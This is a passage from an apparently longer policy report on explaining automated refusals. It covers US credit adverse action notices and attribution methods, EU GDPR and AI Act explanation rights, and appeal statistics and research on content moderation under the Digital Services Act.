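Many lenders use a scorecard, which awards points for each fact about an applicant and adds them up. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to find the principal reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. The principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average.

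In the invented example below, the pass mark is 200 and the applicant scored 164.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances | 30 | 48 | 18 | 50 | 20 |
| Missed payments | 40 | 52 | 12 | 66 | 26 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 34 | 9 | 42 | 17 |
| Recent applications | 22 | 26 | 4 | 28 | 6 |
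| Income | 27 | 24 | −3 | 35 | 8 |
| Time at address | 20 | 18 | −2 | 17 | −3 |
| Total | 164 | 202 | 38 | 238 | 74 |

If the lender compares this applicant with people who barely passed, its four reasons are card balances, missed payments, length of credit history and recent applications. If the comparison is with all applicants, missed payments move to the top and income replaces recent applications. Both lists would be lawful. The first seems more useful to someone who wants to be accepted next time, because it is based on what was enough to pass. It leaves out income because this applicant already had a higher income than the people who barely passed.

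A lender can also use another method if the results are substantially similar to those of either comparison. The regulation doesn't set a number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. It cites no study of readers to support this. This guidance also conflicts somewhat with the CFPB's rule that a lender may not leave out any principal reason. In the example, whether income was a principal reason could depend on which average the lender chose.

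When a lender decides in stages, the reasons must come from the stage at which the applicant failed. If an applicant passes the scorecard but a loan officer then turns them down, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the scorecard counted the same factors. If the score falls in a grey area and the officer then refuses, the reasons must come from both stages. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic denial, the lender must disclose that fact.

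This approach would suit a gate with explicit rules, such as Shaw's. A bank that used such a gate for credit decisions could take the reason for a refusal directly from the rule the application failed. Finding the reason would be harder if the gate were itself a model.

### Models without a points table

On a scorecard, missed payments lower an applicant's score by the same number of points regardless of what else is in the file. In a more complex model, the effect of one factor can depend on the others. The lender then has no fixed points for each factor, so it must choose how to divide the score among the factors before it can explain a refusal.

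Suppose a typical applicant scores 220 and the pass mark is again 200. A missed payment always costs 20 points. A short credit history costs nothing by itself, and neither do several recent applications, but together they cost 40. An applicant with all three scores 160. Here are three ways to measure how much each factor mattered:

| Method | Missed payment | Short history | Recent applications |
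|---|---|---|---|
| Give a typical applicant this one problem | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove this one problem from the refused applicant | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Average over every order of adding the problems | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The first method makes the missed payment the only reason. Without it, though, this applicant would have scored 180 and still been refused, whereas removing either of the other problems would have raised the score to 200. The average in the last row is called a Shapley value, after the economist Lloyd Shapley, and popular explanation software uses approximations of it. Here it divides the 60 lost points equally, which gives the lender three tied reasons but doesn't show that two of them mattered only in combination.

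Correlated factors cause a different problem. People with high card balances also tend to use a large share of their credit limits. One model might take off 30 points for high balances, while another takes off 15 for high balances and 15 for using a large share of the limit. The two models would give almost everyone the same score. But if both also take off 20 points for a missed payment, the main reason for refusing someone with high balances and a missed payment would be the balances in the first model and the missed payment in the second.

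A lender could avoid this by grouping related factors and reporting "card debt" as a single reason worth 30 points, though someone still has to decide which factors belong together. Explanation software can also worsen the problem by changing one factor while holding a closely related one fixed. This tests the model on very rare kinds of applicants, such as people with huge balances who use almost none of their limits, and the training data may include too few of them for the model to give sensible scores.

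One way to check an explanation is to change the factors it names and see whether the score changes. This would catch a tool that named irrelevant factors. It wouldn't settle the disagreement in the table, because every factor there can change the refused applicant's score. A lender therefore needs to decide what its reasons are supposed to show before it can test whether they are right.

### Reasons are not advice

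Even an accurate notice can be hard to use. Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It must also disclose a factor such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant can't see what that has to do with repaying a loan.

The scorecard shows how little this can help. If the applicant reduced their card balances until they earned as many points as the average person who just passed, their score would rise from 164 to 182. Doing the same for missed payments would raise it to 194, which is still a refusal. To reach 203, they would also need a longer credit history, which they could get only by waiting. The notice would list all of these factors, but not how far short the applicant fell on each or that fixing the first two would not be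 enough.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that explanations that highlight particular factors in a decision rely on assumptions that often don't hold in practice. A factor in a model may not correspond to anything a person can do. Changing one factor may also affect others. For example, someone who moves to a better-paid job loses credit for long service with one employer. The lender may have replaced its model by the time the person reapplies. Because the lender chooses which factors to highlight, it also gains some power over what applicants do.

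One reply is that a notice should give the lender's actual reasons, whether or not the applicant can act on them. If lenders had to give only reasons that people could act on, they could leave out age or neighbourhood, among the facts that someone who suspects discrimination would most want to know. This is a good defence of accurate reasons, but notices that gave only those would lack much of the educational value that Congress hoped for in 1976. Lenders could provide both, since the commentary says only that they "need not" explain how a factor counted. A lender is free to add that the applicant's period of residence was too short, or to give separate advice about what would help.

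Such advice would make the notice easier to game if it concerned a factor such as the number of accounts in the earlier lending example. People can already infer much of this from the named factor, because most can guess that missed payments count against them. The omitted details matter more when it isn't obvious whether a factor helps or hurts, and to anyone trying to work out exactly how much change is enough.

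### The CFPB's circulars and their withdrawal

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders had to give specific reasons for refusals even when their models were too complex for them to explain. According to a law firm's summary, Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* (2022), this included models that prevented even the lender from accurately identifying its reasons. The CFPB (2022) made the same point in announcing the circular, which was meant to remind the public and the agencies that enforce the law of lenders' duties.

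The circular also briefly addressed software that explains a model's decisions after the fact. It noted that these explanations are approximations, and that a lender must be able to check their accuracy, which may be impossible for some models. On this view, a lender should not use a model to turn people down if it can't find out the reasons for the refusals.

In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) addressed the sample notices attached to Regulation B, which include a checklist of common reasons. It said that a lender using AI could not tick the nearest reason on the list if none was accurate. A lender also could not give a broad reason in place of a specific one. For instance, if it cut someone's credit limit because of how they spent money, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would need to describe the spending that counted against them.

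The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents the CFPB withdrew that day, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a US consumer advocacy group. The NCLC (2025) advises lawyers that they can still use the withdrawn interpretations in litigation.

The withdrawal left lenders' duty in place, because the circulars only interpreted the Act and the regulation. Regulation B still requires specific reasons, and the commentary still requires them to describe accurately the factors that the lender "actually considered or scored". It makes no exception for complex models. The sample forms also remain. CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, a copy of the regulations checked in August 2026, includes ten of them. The withdrawal did remove the CFPB's explicit statement that these requirements apply to AI in the way the circulars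 described. A lender could now argue for a looser reading with less risk that its regulator would contradict it, although a court could still reject the argument.

On the same day, the CFPB withdrew a 2022 opinion about people who already have credit. Regulation B still defines adverse action to include closing an account or making its terms worse, with some exceptions, such as changes that affect nearly all accounts of the same kind.

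The CFPB's *Final Rule* (2026), published on 22 April and effective from 21 July, changed the regulation's provisions on disparate impact, discouragement of applicants and special purpose credit programs, but not its rules on notices. Disparate impact means harm to a protected group from a rule that looks neutral. The CFPB now holds that the Act does not allow disparate impact claims, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). It adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it. The NCLC says the other changes weaken the ban on discouraging applicants and practically end for-profit lenders' use of special purpose credit programs.

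These changes may make notices less useful for challenging discrimination. Suppose a lender turns people down because of their length of residence, and this excludes far more members of one ethnic group than of others. The notice would still name that factor, but Regulation B now offers less support for a challenge by an applicant who cannot show that the lender meant to discriminate. Another 2026 rule, effective from 30 June, narrowed the data that lenders must collect about small-business lending (KPMG, 2026), so outsiders will have less data for spotting such patterns across business loans.

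### Europe's right to an explanation

European law starts from personal data rather than credit. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when software makes a decision about them without human involvement and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. In most cases where the GDPR permits such decisions, people also have the right to give their own view, contest the result, and have a human step in.

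This left room for a credit agency to argue that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The lender, in turn, might have an employee approve each refusal and argue that its decision was not fully automated. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, made the first argument when a woman who had been refused a loan asked how it had scored her. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, so the agency can be required to give the explanation.

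The SCHUFA ruling left open how much the agency had to explain. The Court of Justice of the European Union took up that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her equal weight. The information she received suggested that her credit was very good, even though the phone company had refused her for poor credit.

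An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the agency had not explained enough, but CK received no further explanation. When she tried to enforce that decision, another court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included the personal data the agency had used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to disclose scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check whether the explanation was true.

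The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She had to be able to understand which data the agency had used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because neither would be concise and easy to understand. The Court also ruled that complexity was no excuse for failing to explain. The CFPB had taken the same position in its first circular, which it withdrew less than three months after the Court's ruling.

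The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, and it could tell her more than a US notice would. For example, "two more years at your address would have been enough" gives the direction and size of the change needed, which "length of residence" alone does not. But the Court left this as an option for the Austrian court to consider. It also treated the right to contest a decision as the main purpose of the explanation, and advice about an easy change may not help CK contest hers.

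The agency also had to explain why its actual assessment differed from the favourable one it had described to CK. This matters because a clear but false explanation could completely mislead a person. CK could use a separate right to see her data to check whether the agency held the right information about her.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it could withhold further information as a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied people access if it would reveal one. The Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. An agency that wants to protect a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the disputed information to a court or the data protection authority, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the customer can see.

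Under this procedure, a judge could inspect the formula and the comparison scores, confirm that the agency's simpler account was accurate, and give CK only that account. But this remedy is slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian decision in CK's favour and the Court's ruling, and the national court still had to decide the dispute, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). US lenders need such a procedure less because they can usually name a factor without revealing their formula.

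### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can ask a business that uses certain high-risk AI systems to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on them, and they must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope, a leasing industry trade body, notes that the Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk.

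Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It could fill a gap in the GDPR when a loan officer makes the final decision with help from an AI system, because it covers decisions taken "on the basis of" the system's output, even if they are not fully automated.

| | US adverse action notice | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Credit decisions by people or software | Fully automated decisions with significant effects | Significant decisions based on a high-risk AI system |
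| How a person gets it | Lender sends a notice, but may give reasons only on request | On request | On request |
| Who explains | The lender | Whoever controls the data, which may be a credit agency | The business using the system |
| Main content | Principal reasons | How the person's data led to the result | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

It is unclear when people can begin to use Article 86. Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and the EU did not postpone Article 86. But a set of amendments called the AI Omnibus delayed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) gives the amendments' publication date as 24 July 2026. The text from the Council of the EU (2026) moves the start of the classification rules to 2 December 2027 for the group that includes credit scoring.

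A lender could argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027, because no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. A refused applicant could argue that the right itself is already in force, but the lender's reading fits the structure of the Act better. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, warns in *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* that the delay leaves people without protections they had expected from August 2026.

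The amended Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were in use before its rules for them begin to apply, until their design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender that kept its old scoring model unchanged could therefore argue that Article 86 did not cover it even after December 2027. The GDPR would still apply to fully automated decisions.

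### When a bank must not explain

US banks must file a suspicious activity report with the government when they detect certain signs of money laundering or other crimes. The Bank Secrecy Act forbids them to tell anyone involved in the transaction about the report. A customer who learned of it could move the money or destroy evidence, so Congress put the investigation ahead of the customer's interest in an explanation.

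The ban covers the report and anything that would reveal that it exists, but it does not make every underlying fact secret. A bank that turns down a loan after filing a report must still comply with Regulation B. It could tell the applicant that it was unable to verify their income, if that was a principal reason, but not that it had reported them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers only credit, so a bank that closes someone's current account may not have to give a reason.

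An AI agent could break this rule by accident. If a gate's message mentions a report, the agent may repeat it when the customer asks why a payment failed. The safest course is to leave the report out of any text that reaches the model. But if the bank's agent explains every other blocked payment in detail, a customer who gets a bare denial may still guess the reason. To avoid that, the bank would need to use the same brief message for some ordinary blocks, and those customers would lose an explanation the law allowed them to have.

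## Official records: appeals against platform moderation decisions

US credit law gives people reasons for a refusal but no right to appeal. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, provides for both. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must send the user a statement of reasons for the restriction. The user can then complain to the platform and take the dispute to an outside body. Platforms and outside bodies both publish how often they reverse decisions, so there is now a large public record of restrictions that were overturned on review.

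### Three steps after a removal

Article 17 of the Act, whose adopted text the Council of the EU published, applies when a hosting service restricts something because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms. Restrictions include removing or demoting a post, stopping payments and suspending an account. If the service has the user's contact details, it must send a statement by the date the restriction starts. The statement must cover:

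- what the service did and, where relevant, in which countries and for how long
- the facts it relied on, including whether someone had reported the content
- any use of automated tools to find the content or make the decision
- the law or term that it applied, and why the content falls under it
- how the user can challenge the decision

This is more than a US adverse action notice must contain, because a lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant. But a platform doesn't have to tell users what change would make a post acceptable. The Act calls in particular for enough information to let users challenge the decision, much as the EU's Court of Justice did in its ruling on CK's credit assessment.

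Platforms don't have to provide a statement for "deceptive high-volume commercial content" (roughly, spam). The risk that people will use explanations to get around the rules is a good argument for this exception. A spammer who learns which phrase set off a filter can change it in the next ten thousand messages, and probably has no interest in complying. EU lawmakers required platforms to give other users an explanation, despite the risk that some would use it to evade the rule.

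Users can then complain to the platform under Article 20, which doesn't apply to most small companies. Complaining is free, and they have at least six months to do it. People who reported someone else's post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds, and must give reasons for its answer.

Article 20 also bars platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means and requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions. The ban covers only complaints, so a gate can still remove a post without human involvement. The Act doesn't specify how closely a person must look at each complaint, so a platform might argue that it's enough for an employee to approve a long list of software recommendations. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) records a question to the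 European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, about how it enforces this ban.

Under Article 21, users can also take the dispute to any outside body that a national regulator has certified to hear it. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. Both sides must engage in good faith, but the decision isn't binding, and users can still go to court at any stage. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) counts eleven certified bodies. All are currently free to users, and the platform pays regardless of who wins.

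Someone could use free complaints to work out a rule by trial and error, as the applicant in the earlier example does with a secret loan limit. The Act limits this by requiring platforms to warn people who frequently send obviously unfounded complaints, and then to stop processing their complaints for a time.

### What the statements contain

Platforms must also submit their statements of reasons to a public database, which the EU set up in September 2023. *Automated Transparency* (2024) traces this duty to Article 24 of the Act. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) points out that the data are self-reported.

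In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) examined whether an outsider could use these entries to understand and challenge a decision. The database's form has 35 fields, which cover who decided, on what facts, under which rule and with what result. It has no field for why the matter was in doubt, what would have to stay true for the restriction to remain, whether someone else could reproduce the decision, or how to challenge it.

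Brandes then examined 25 real statements, each from a different platform. In 18, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule, although the form has a field for that. Most of the 18 restated the rule or category, described the process, or named no rule. On a stricter reading, 24 of the 25 did not explain the decision.

The exception concerned a browser extension that asked for two named permissions it did not use. The developer could dispute this by showing that the extension does use them, or comply by removing them. Huang and Grote argued that one explanation can't support both a challenge and recourse, but this one seems to, because it gives a fact that the developer can both check and change.

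Only one statement in the sample told the user how to get a restriction lifted. It told a host that they could offer short-term stays again once they updated their registration information. Such advice would be the most direct help to someone who wants to comply, but the Act doesn't require it and the form has no field for it.

In some entries, the platform filled in a required field without explaining its decision. One gave the facts relied on as "VIDE", French for "empty". In another, the platform said it did not know the content's date and had entered the date of the decision so that the upload would work. A third listed five possible reasons for the same restriction.

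The sample is small, and 23 of the 25 statements came from a single day. A language model coded them and Brandes checked its grades, but there was no independent human coder. The public entries may also contain less information than the messages users received. For example, none of the 25 included a way to challenge the decision, but Article 17 requires that information only in the user's copy. The audit is therefore better evidence about what the public can check than about what users know.

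### How often appeals succeed

Users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

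In the same half-year, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms rather than to remove content reported as illegal. Most disputes are therefore about whether a platform applied its own rules correctly, and the same would be true of disputes about a bank's gate.

The 50 million reversals show that a second look changes many decisions, but not how much the statements of reasons contributed, because the figures don't separate users who received a good explanation from those who received a poor one or none. The figures also don't include whether users followed the rules afterwards.

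The most detailed figures come from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report*, which covers April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre is an outside body that hears disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It started with a grant from the trust that runs the Oversight Board, a review body that Meta created and funded (Tech Policy Press, 2025).

The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes during the year. About 12,400 were eligible, meaning that they fell within its scope and contained enough information. It asks the platform for the content in dispute, and if nothing arrives within 30 days it may make a default decision in the user's favour. These were the results:

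| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Overturned after review | 1,714 |
| Upheld after review | 1,193 |
| Default decision for the user | 7,378 |
| Total | 10,285 |

The overturn rate is the share of reviewed decisions that an appeal reverses. Here it depends on what one counts as reviewed:

Content reviewed: 1,714 / (1,714 + 1,193) = 59%

Defaults included: (1,714 + 7,378) / 10,285 = 88%

The 88% figure mostly measures how often platforms failed to send the content. In a default decision, the Centre does not establish whether the platform was right. Tech Policy Press reported in October 2025 that the Centre had overturned over three-quarters of the first 1,500 decisions, but that figure also combined default decisions with those in which the Centre reviewed the content.

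*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases. That rate partly reflects missing information. Among disputes about restricted content that the platform should have supplied, User Rights decided 66% on the basis of missing information, nearly always for the user. In cases with a full legal review, it disagreed with the platform 72.1% of the time. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, which benefits if outside review looks useful.

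The 59% figure is more informative, but it combines very different disputes:

| What the platform did | Eligible disputes | Reviewed with content | Overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left reported content up | Nearly 5,000 | About 2,160 | 63% |
| Removed the user's content | About 2,000 | About 590 | 52% |
| Suspended the user's account | Over 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

In about three-quarters of the reviewed cases, someone had reported a post and the platform had left it up. Excluding those cases leaves about 750, and Appeals Centre Europe overturned just under half of them. That figure is more relevant to vetoes than 59%.

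### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

None of these percentages measures how often moderation goes wrong, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, and 20,000 of the removals (2%) are mistakes. If users appeal one in ten of the mistaken removals and one in 500 of the correct ones, the platform receives 2,000 appeals against mistakes and 1,960 against correct decisions. A perfect reviewer would overturn 2,000 of the 3,960 decisions, or about half, even though the platform was right 98% of the time.

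Another platform might make mistakes in half of its removals and have users who are all equally likely to appeal. Its overturn rate would also be about half. More generally, if e is the error rate, a is the chance that a wrongly blocked user appeals and b is the chance that a correctly blocked user appeals, then with a perfect reviewer:

overturn rate = e·a / (e·a + (1 − e)·b)

Appeal records give only the overturn rate. To find e, someone would have to review a random sample of all decisions, including those nobody appealed. Users seem to appeal only a small share of decisions. Brandes notes that the public database listed more than 4.7 billion statements on 16 November 2026, compared with the 165 million appeals the Commission counted in two years.

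The error rate can also be higher than the overturn rate if wrongly blocked users appeal less often than users who broke the rules. Wrongly blocked users may not know that they can appeal, or may have received a statement so vague that they can't tell what to dispute.

Better explanations can also change the overturn rate. Suppose the platform in the example starts writing clearer statements, and half of the 1,960 correctly blocked users who would have appealed now accept the decision. The reviewer then overturns 2,000 of 2,980 decisions, or 67%. The platform makes the same number of mistakes as before, but an operator that watched only its overturn rate might conclude that its gate had become worse.

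The real records are strongly selected in this way. Three civil society organisations that campaign against hate speech or study how the media report on minorities submitted more than 1,000 of the cases that Appeals Centre Europe reviewed, over a third of the total. All of these cases concerned content that platforms had left up, and the Centre overturned 68% of the platforms' decisions. Some organisations submit cases partly to document platforms' failures, so they have reason to pick clear ones.

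The overturn rate also varies widely between rules. Among removals, the Centre overturned 65% of decisions about restricted goods and services but none of the 12 about misinformation. An average over all rules can therefore change just because users appeal a different mix of decisions.

Fees also affect who appeals. Sullivan and colleagues argue that free appeals encourage quantity over quality. They describe a laboratory experiment in which Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec used a game to imitate content moderation. Platforms in the game made more accurate decisions when an outside body could review those decisions. But the outside body's rulings were binding, and complainants paid a substantial fee that they got back only if they won.

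The current system has neither feature, so the experiment gives it only limited support. A fee would probably discourage people who expected to lose, which could raise the overturn rate without any change in moderation. It would also deter some people with good cases but little money. Sullivan and colleagues write from experience with a working group of platforms, and platforms would pay for fewer disputes if users faced a fee.

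Outside bodies may have an incentive to side with users, because users choose which body hears their dispute and might prefer one with a reputation for siding with them. The Act forbids these bodies to tie their members' pay to the outcome of a case. Whether the incentive affects decisions can't be determined from the published figures.

### Suspended accounts and missing evidence

Account suspensions were the most common type of eligible dispute at Appeals Centre Europe and the type it could review least often. By the end of March 2026, the Centre had received the relevant content and made a decision in fewer than 150 of the more than 5,000 eligible suspension disputes, or under 3%. More than 4,600 of the disputes concerned Facebook or Instagram, and Meta sent the content in fewer than 100 of those.

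Two cases that the Centre did review show why the content matters. TikTok suspended a user in the Netherlands under its rules on violence and crime for a post that praised throwing a brick into someone's apartment, and the Centre upheld the suspension. TikTok also suspended a user in Romania for hate speech, but the Centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group. TikTok later told the Centre that it had implemented the decision.

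Reviewers need the evidence as well as the reason to decide an appeal. In both cases, the platform could have given the user a clear reason, but a reviewer who saw only "violence" or "hate speech" could not have told the sound decision from the bad one.

The Centre asks platforms for the last piece of content that supposedly broke the rules before a suspension, but complains that they sometimes say they can't find it or send the user's profile description instead. Some argue that Article 21 doesn't cover suspensions for repeated violations, but the Centre disagrees. Eder and colleagues' technical explanation is that some platforms struggle to trace a decision from start to finish and compile the user's history. Even the last post may not be enough to judge a suspension that rests on several violations.

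The same difficulty could arise with AI agents. If a log recorded only the rule that a proposed action failed, and not the action itself and the facts behind the verdict, people would know the reason for the veto but couldn't review it.

A user who wins a dispute through a default decision often doesn't recover the account. Appeals Centre Europe receives messages every week from users who feel the process has fallen short, and platforms don't consistently tell it whether they have followed its decisions. Of more than 1,000 decisions it issued on the three organisations' reports, it knows of only a handful that platforms implemented. It took 65 days on average to reach a decision.

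User Rights more closely tracked what platforms did after its decisions. Platforms ended up handling the content as it recommended in 64.9% of cases overall, including cases where it had agreed with the platform. The rate was close to 90% at TikTok but about 13% at Meta's platforms. Eder and colleagues also report that complainants got what they wanted 69% of the time at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and less than 7% at Meta's platforms.

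Some disputes end before any ruling, because User Rights first passes the complainant's explanation to the platform, which can then reverse its decision. Such reversals settled 35.8% of completed cases, though the share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. The user's explanation may have revealed a mistake, or the platform may have preferred not to continue the dispute.

On 13 November 2026, the European Commission published its *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, which it had commissioned from outside researchers. The study concludes that the system is working but depends on better cooperation. It examines five problem areas, including the exchange of case information, the implementation of decisions, and how platforms tell users that outside dispute settlement bodies exist.

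### What Meta must change

Users also need to be able to submit evidence. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reports that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users challenge moderation decisions effectively. The Commission had been investigating Meta since April 2024. Its finding was preliminary, so Meta could still respond.

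According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, users appealing Meta's decisions did not seem able to explain why they disagreed or provide supporting evidence. Article 20 of the DSA requires a complaint system that lets people submit precise and well-supported complaints.

A Commission official said that people had great difficulty appealing when Meta blocked a Facebook page, according to heise online's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems*. The owner could not, for example, attach a document to prove that the page was theirs. The Commission had received hundreds of complaints about Meta's platforms.

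Meta then offered commitments, which the Commission made legally binding on 30 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, the company has four months to implement them, which means by the end of March 2027.

Meta must add a text box where users can explain their appeals and let them attach up to three supporting files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). The other commitments concern reports of illegal content, which users will be able to start within two clicks instead of 11 to 20.

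These changes could help most when the user has information the platform lacked. A page owner can now prove ownership, and a photographer can explain a picture's context. The changes help less when Meta's reason is too vague to answer, because a user told only that their account broke "community standards" has no specific claim to rebut in the text box. None of the reported commitments requires Meta to write more specific statements of reasons or to send more content to outside bodies.

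It is also unclear who will read the new evidence. Ströbele Romero (2026) writes in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that unjustified account bans remain a large problem, possibly because Meta relies on automation to moderate content and, apparently, to handle complaints. Martha Dimitratou of Repro Uncensored, which documented more than 700 reports of online censorship across Europe in 2026, wants Meta to explain who will check the files and what part automation will play. Dimitratou also wants the Commission to press for deadlines for lifting wrongful bans.

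Meta avoided a possible fine by making the commitments. The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the case did not mean it had found that Meta followed all the rules on reporting content, and that it could open new proceedings. The Commission has no open proceedings on Meta's moderation or complaint system, but other parts of the investigation continue.

Comparing Meta's reversal rates before and after March 2027 will give only weak evidence of whether the changes worked, because the text box may lead to better complaints but may also attract people who would not have appealed before. A fairer test would be to give the new form to a random half of the users who start an appeal. Reviewers who don't know which form each person used would then check a sample of the decisions.

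## Field observation: what users do after a removal is explained

Researchers have tracked whether users follow the rules after losing a post, mostly on Reddit. Appeal records can reveal mistaken removals, but they don't show this later behavior. Reddit has tens of thousands of communities called subreddits, each with its own rules and moderators. Moderators often reply in public to a post they remove, so outsiders can read the reason and then count the user's later removals.

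### Removals with and without a reason

*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) used a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. Some users who had a post removed received an explanation and others did not. The researchers linked the explanations to how much people posted later and how many of those posts moderators removed. Many explanations taught users about a community's norms. Users who received an explanation tended to post better in that community afterwards, according to *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2024), a later study of people who see explanations addressed to others.

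Everyone in this comparison lost a post but only some learned why, so it bears directly on whether reasons help. However, nobody assigned the explanations at random. If moderators explained removals to newcomers who seemed to have made an honest mistake, and silently deleted posts by obvious troublemakers, the newcomers would behave better later even if none of them read the explanation. A researcher can adjust for recorded differences, such as how often someone posted before, but not for a moderator's impression of them.

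*Balancing Acts* (Shan and Qiu, 2026) deals with part of this problem by comparing how users changed after losing a post with how other users changed over the same time, which removes trends that affect everyone. The data covered about 10,000 users in 40 subreddits and more than 99,000 posts, according to a University of Florida summary, *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026). After a removal, users broke fewer rules and received more upvotes, Reddit's measure of approval. Both effects were stronger when users also received an explanation or guidelines, though the measured size of this extra benefit still depends on which users moderators chose to answer.

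### What a removal does without the reason

People may calm down after an outburst whether or not anyone deletes it. Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019), in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, saw signs of this on ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Users' rule-breaking had been rising before the removed comment, and it fell afterwards. The removal may have caused the fall, or moderators may just have stepped in when the user was angriest.

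To separate these explanations, Srinivasan and colleagues used the moderators' delays. In about 40% of cases, moderators took more than two hours to remove a comment, and some users kept commenting in the meantime. The researchers compared a user's last comment before the removal with their first one after it. They then subtracted the change over a similar period in a matched user, whose own bad comment was still up because moderators took slightly longer to reach it:

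effect = (c<sub>after</sub> − c<sub>before</sub>) − (m<sub>after</sub> − m<sub>before</sub>)

Here c is the share of comments by the first group of users that moderators eventually removed, and m is the same share for their matches. The researchers found 1,139 matched cases within the same discussion and 775 in other discussions. In both sets, removal reduced rule-breaking in the next comment. They found no evidence that it reduced swearing or made people more persuasive. The method covers only one comment on each side of the removal, so it can't show whether the improvement lasted.

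The ChangeMyView study can't isolate the effect of the explanation either. Moderators usually replied with the reason and told the user how to appeal, and a third removal within six months led to a temporary ban. The user's next comment may have improved because of the reason, the removal itself or the risk of a ban.

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied Facebook's automated moderation of comments. Facebook's software scored each comment on how likely it was to break the rules on violence and incitement. If the score was above one cut-off, Facebook hid the comment from the default view. If it was above a higher one, Facebook deleted the comment and warned its author. Comments just above and just below a cut-off are nearly alike, so a sudden difference in what their authors do next is probably due to the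 deletion.

The cut-off was not absolute, because user reports could remove a comment below it and other systems could spare one above it. The researchers therefore calculated:

effect of deletion = jump in later rule-breaking at the cut-off / jump in the chance of deletion at the cut-off

For example, if crossing the cut-off raised the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points and reduced later rule-breaking by 0.06 comments per person, a deletion would reduce later rule-breaking by 0.12 comments.

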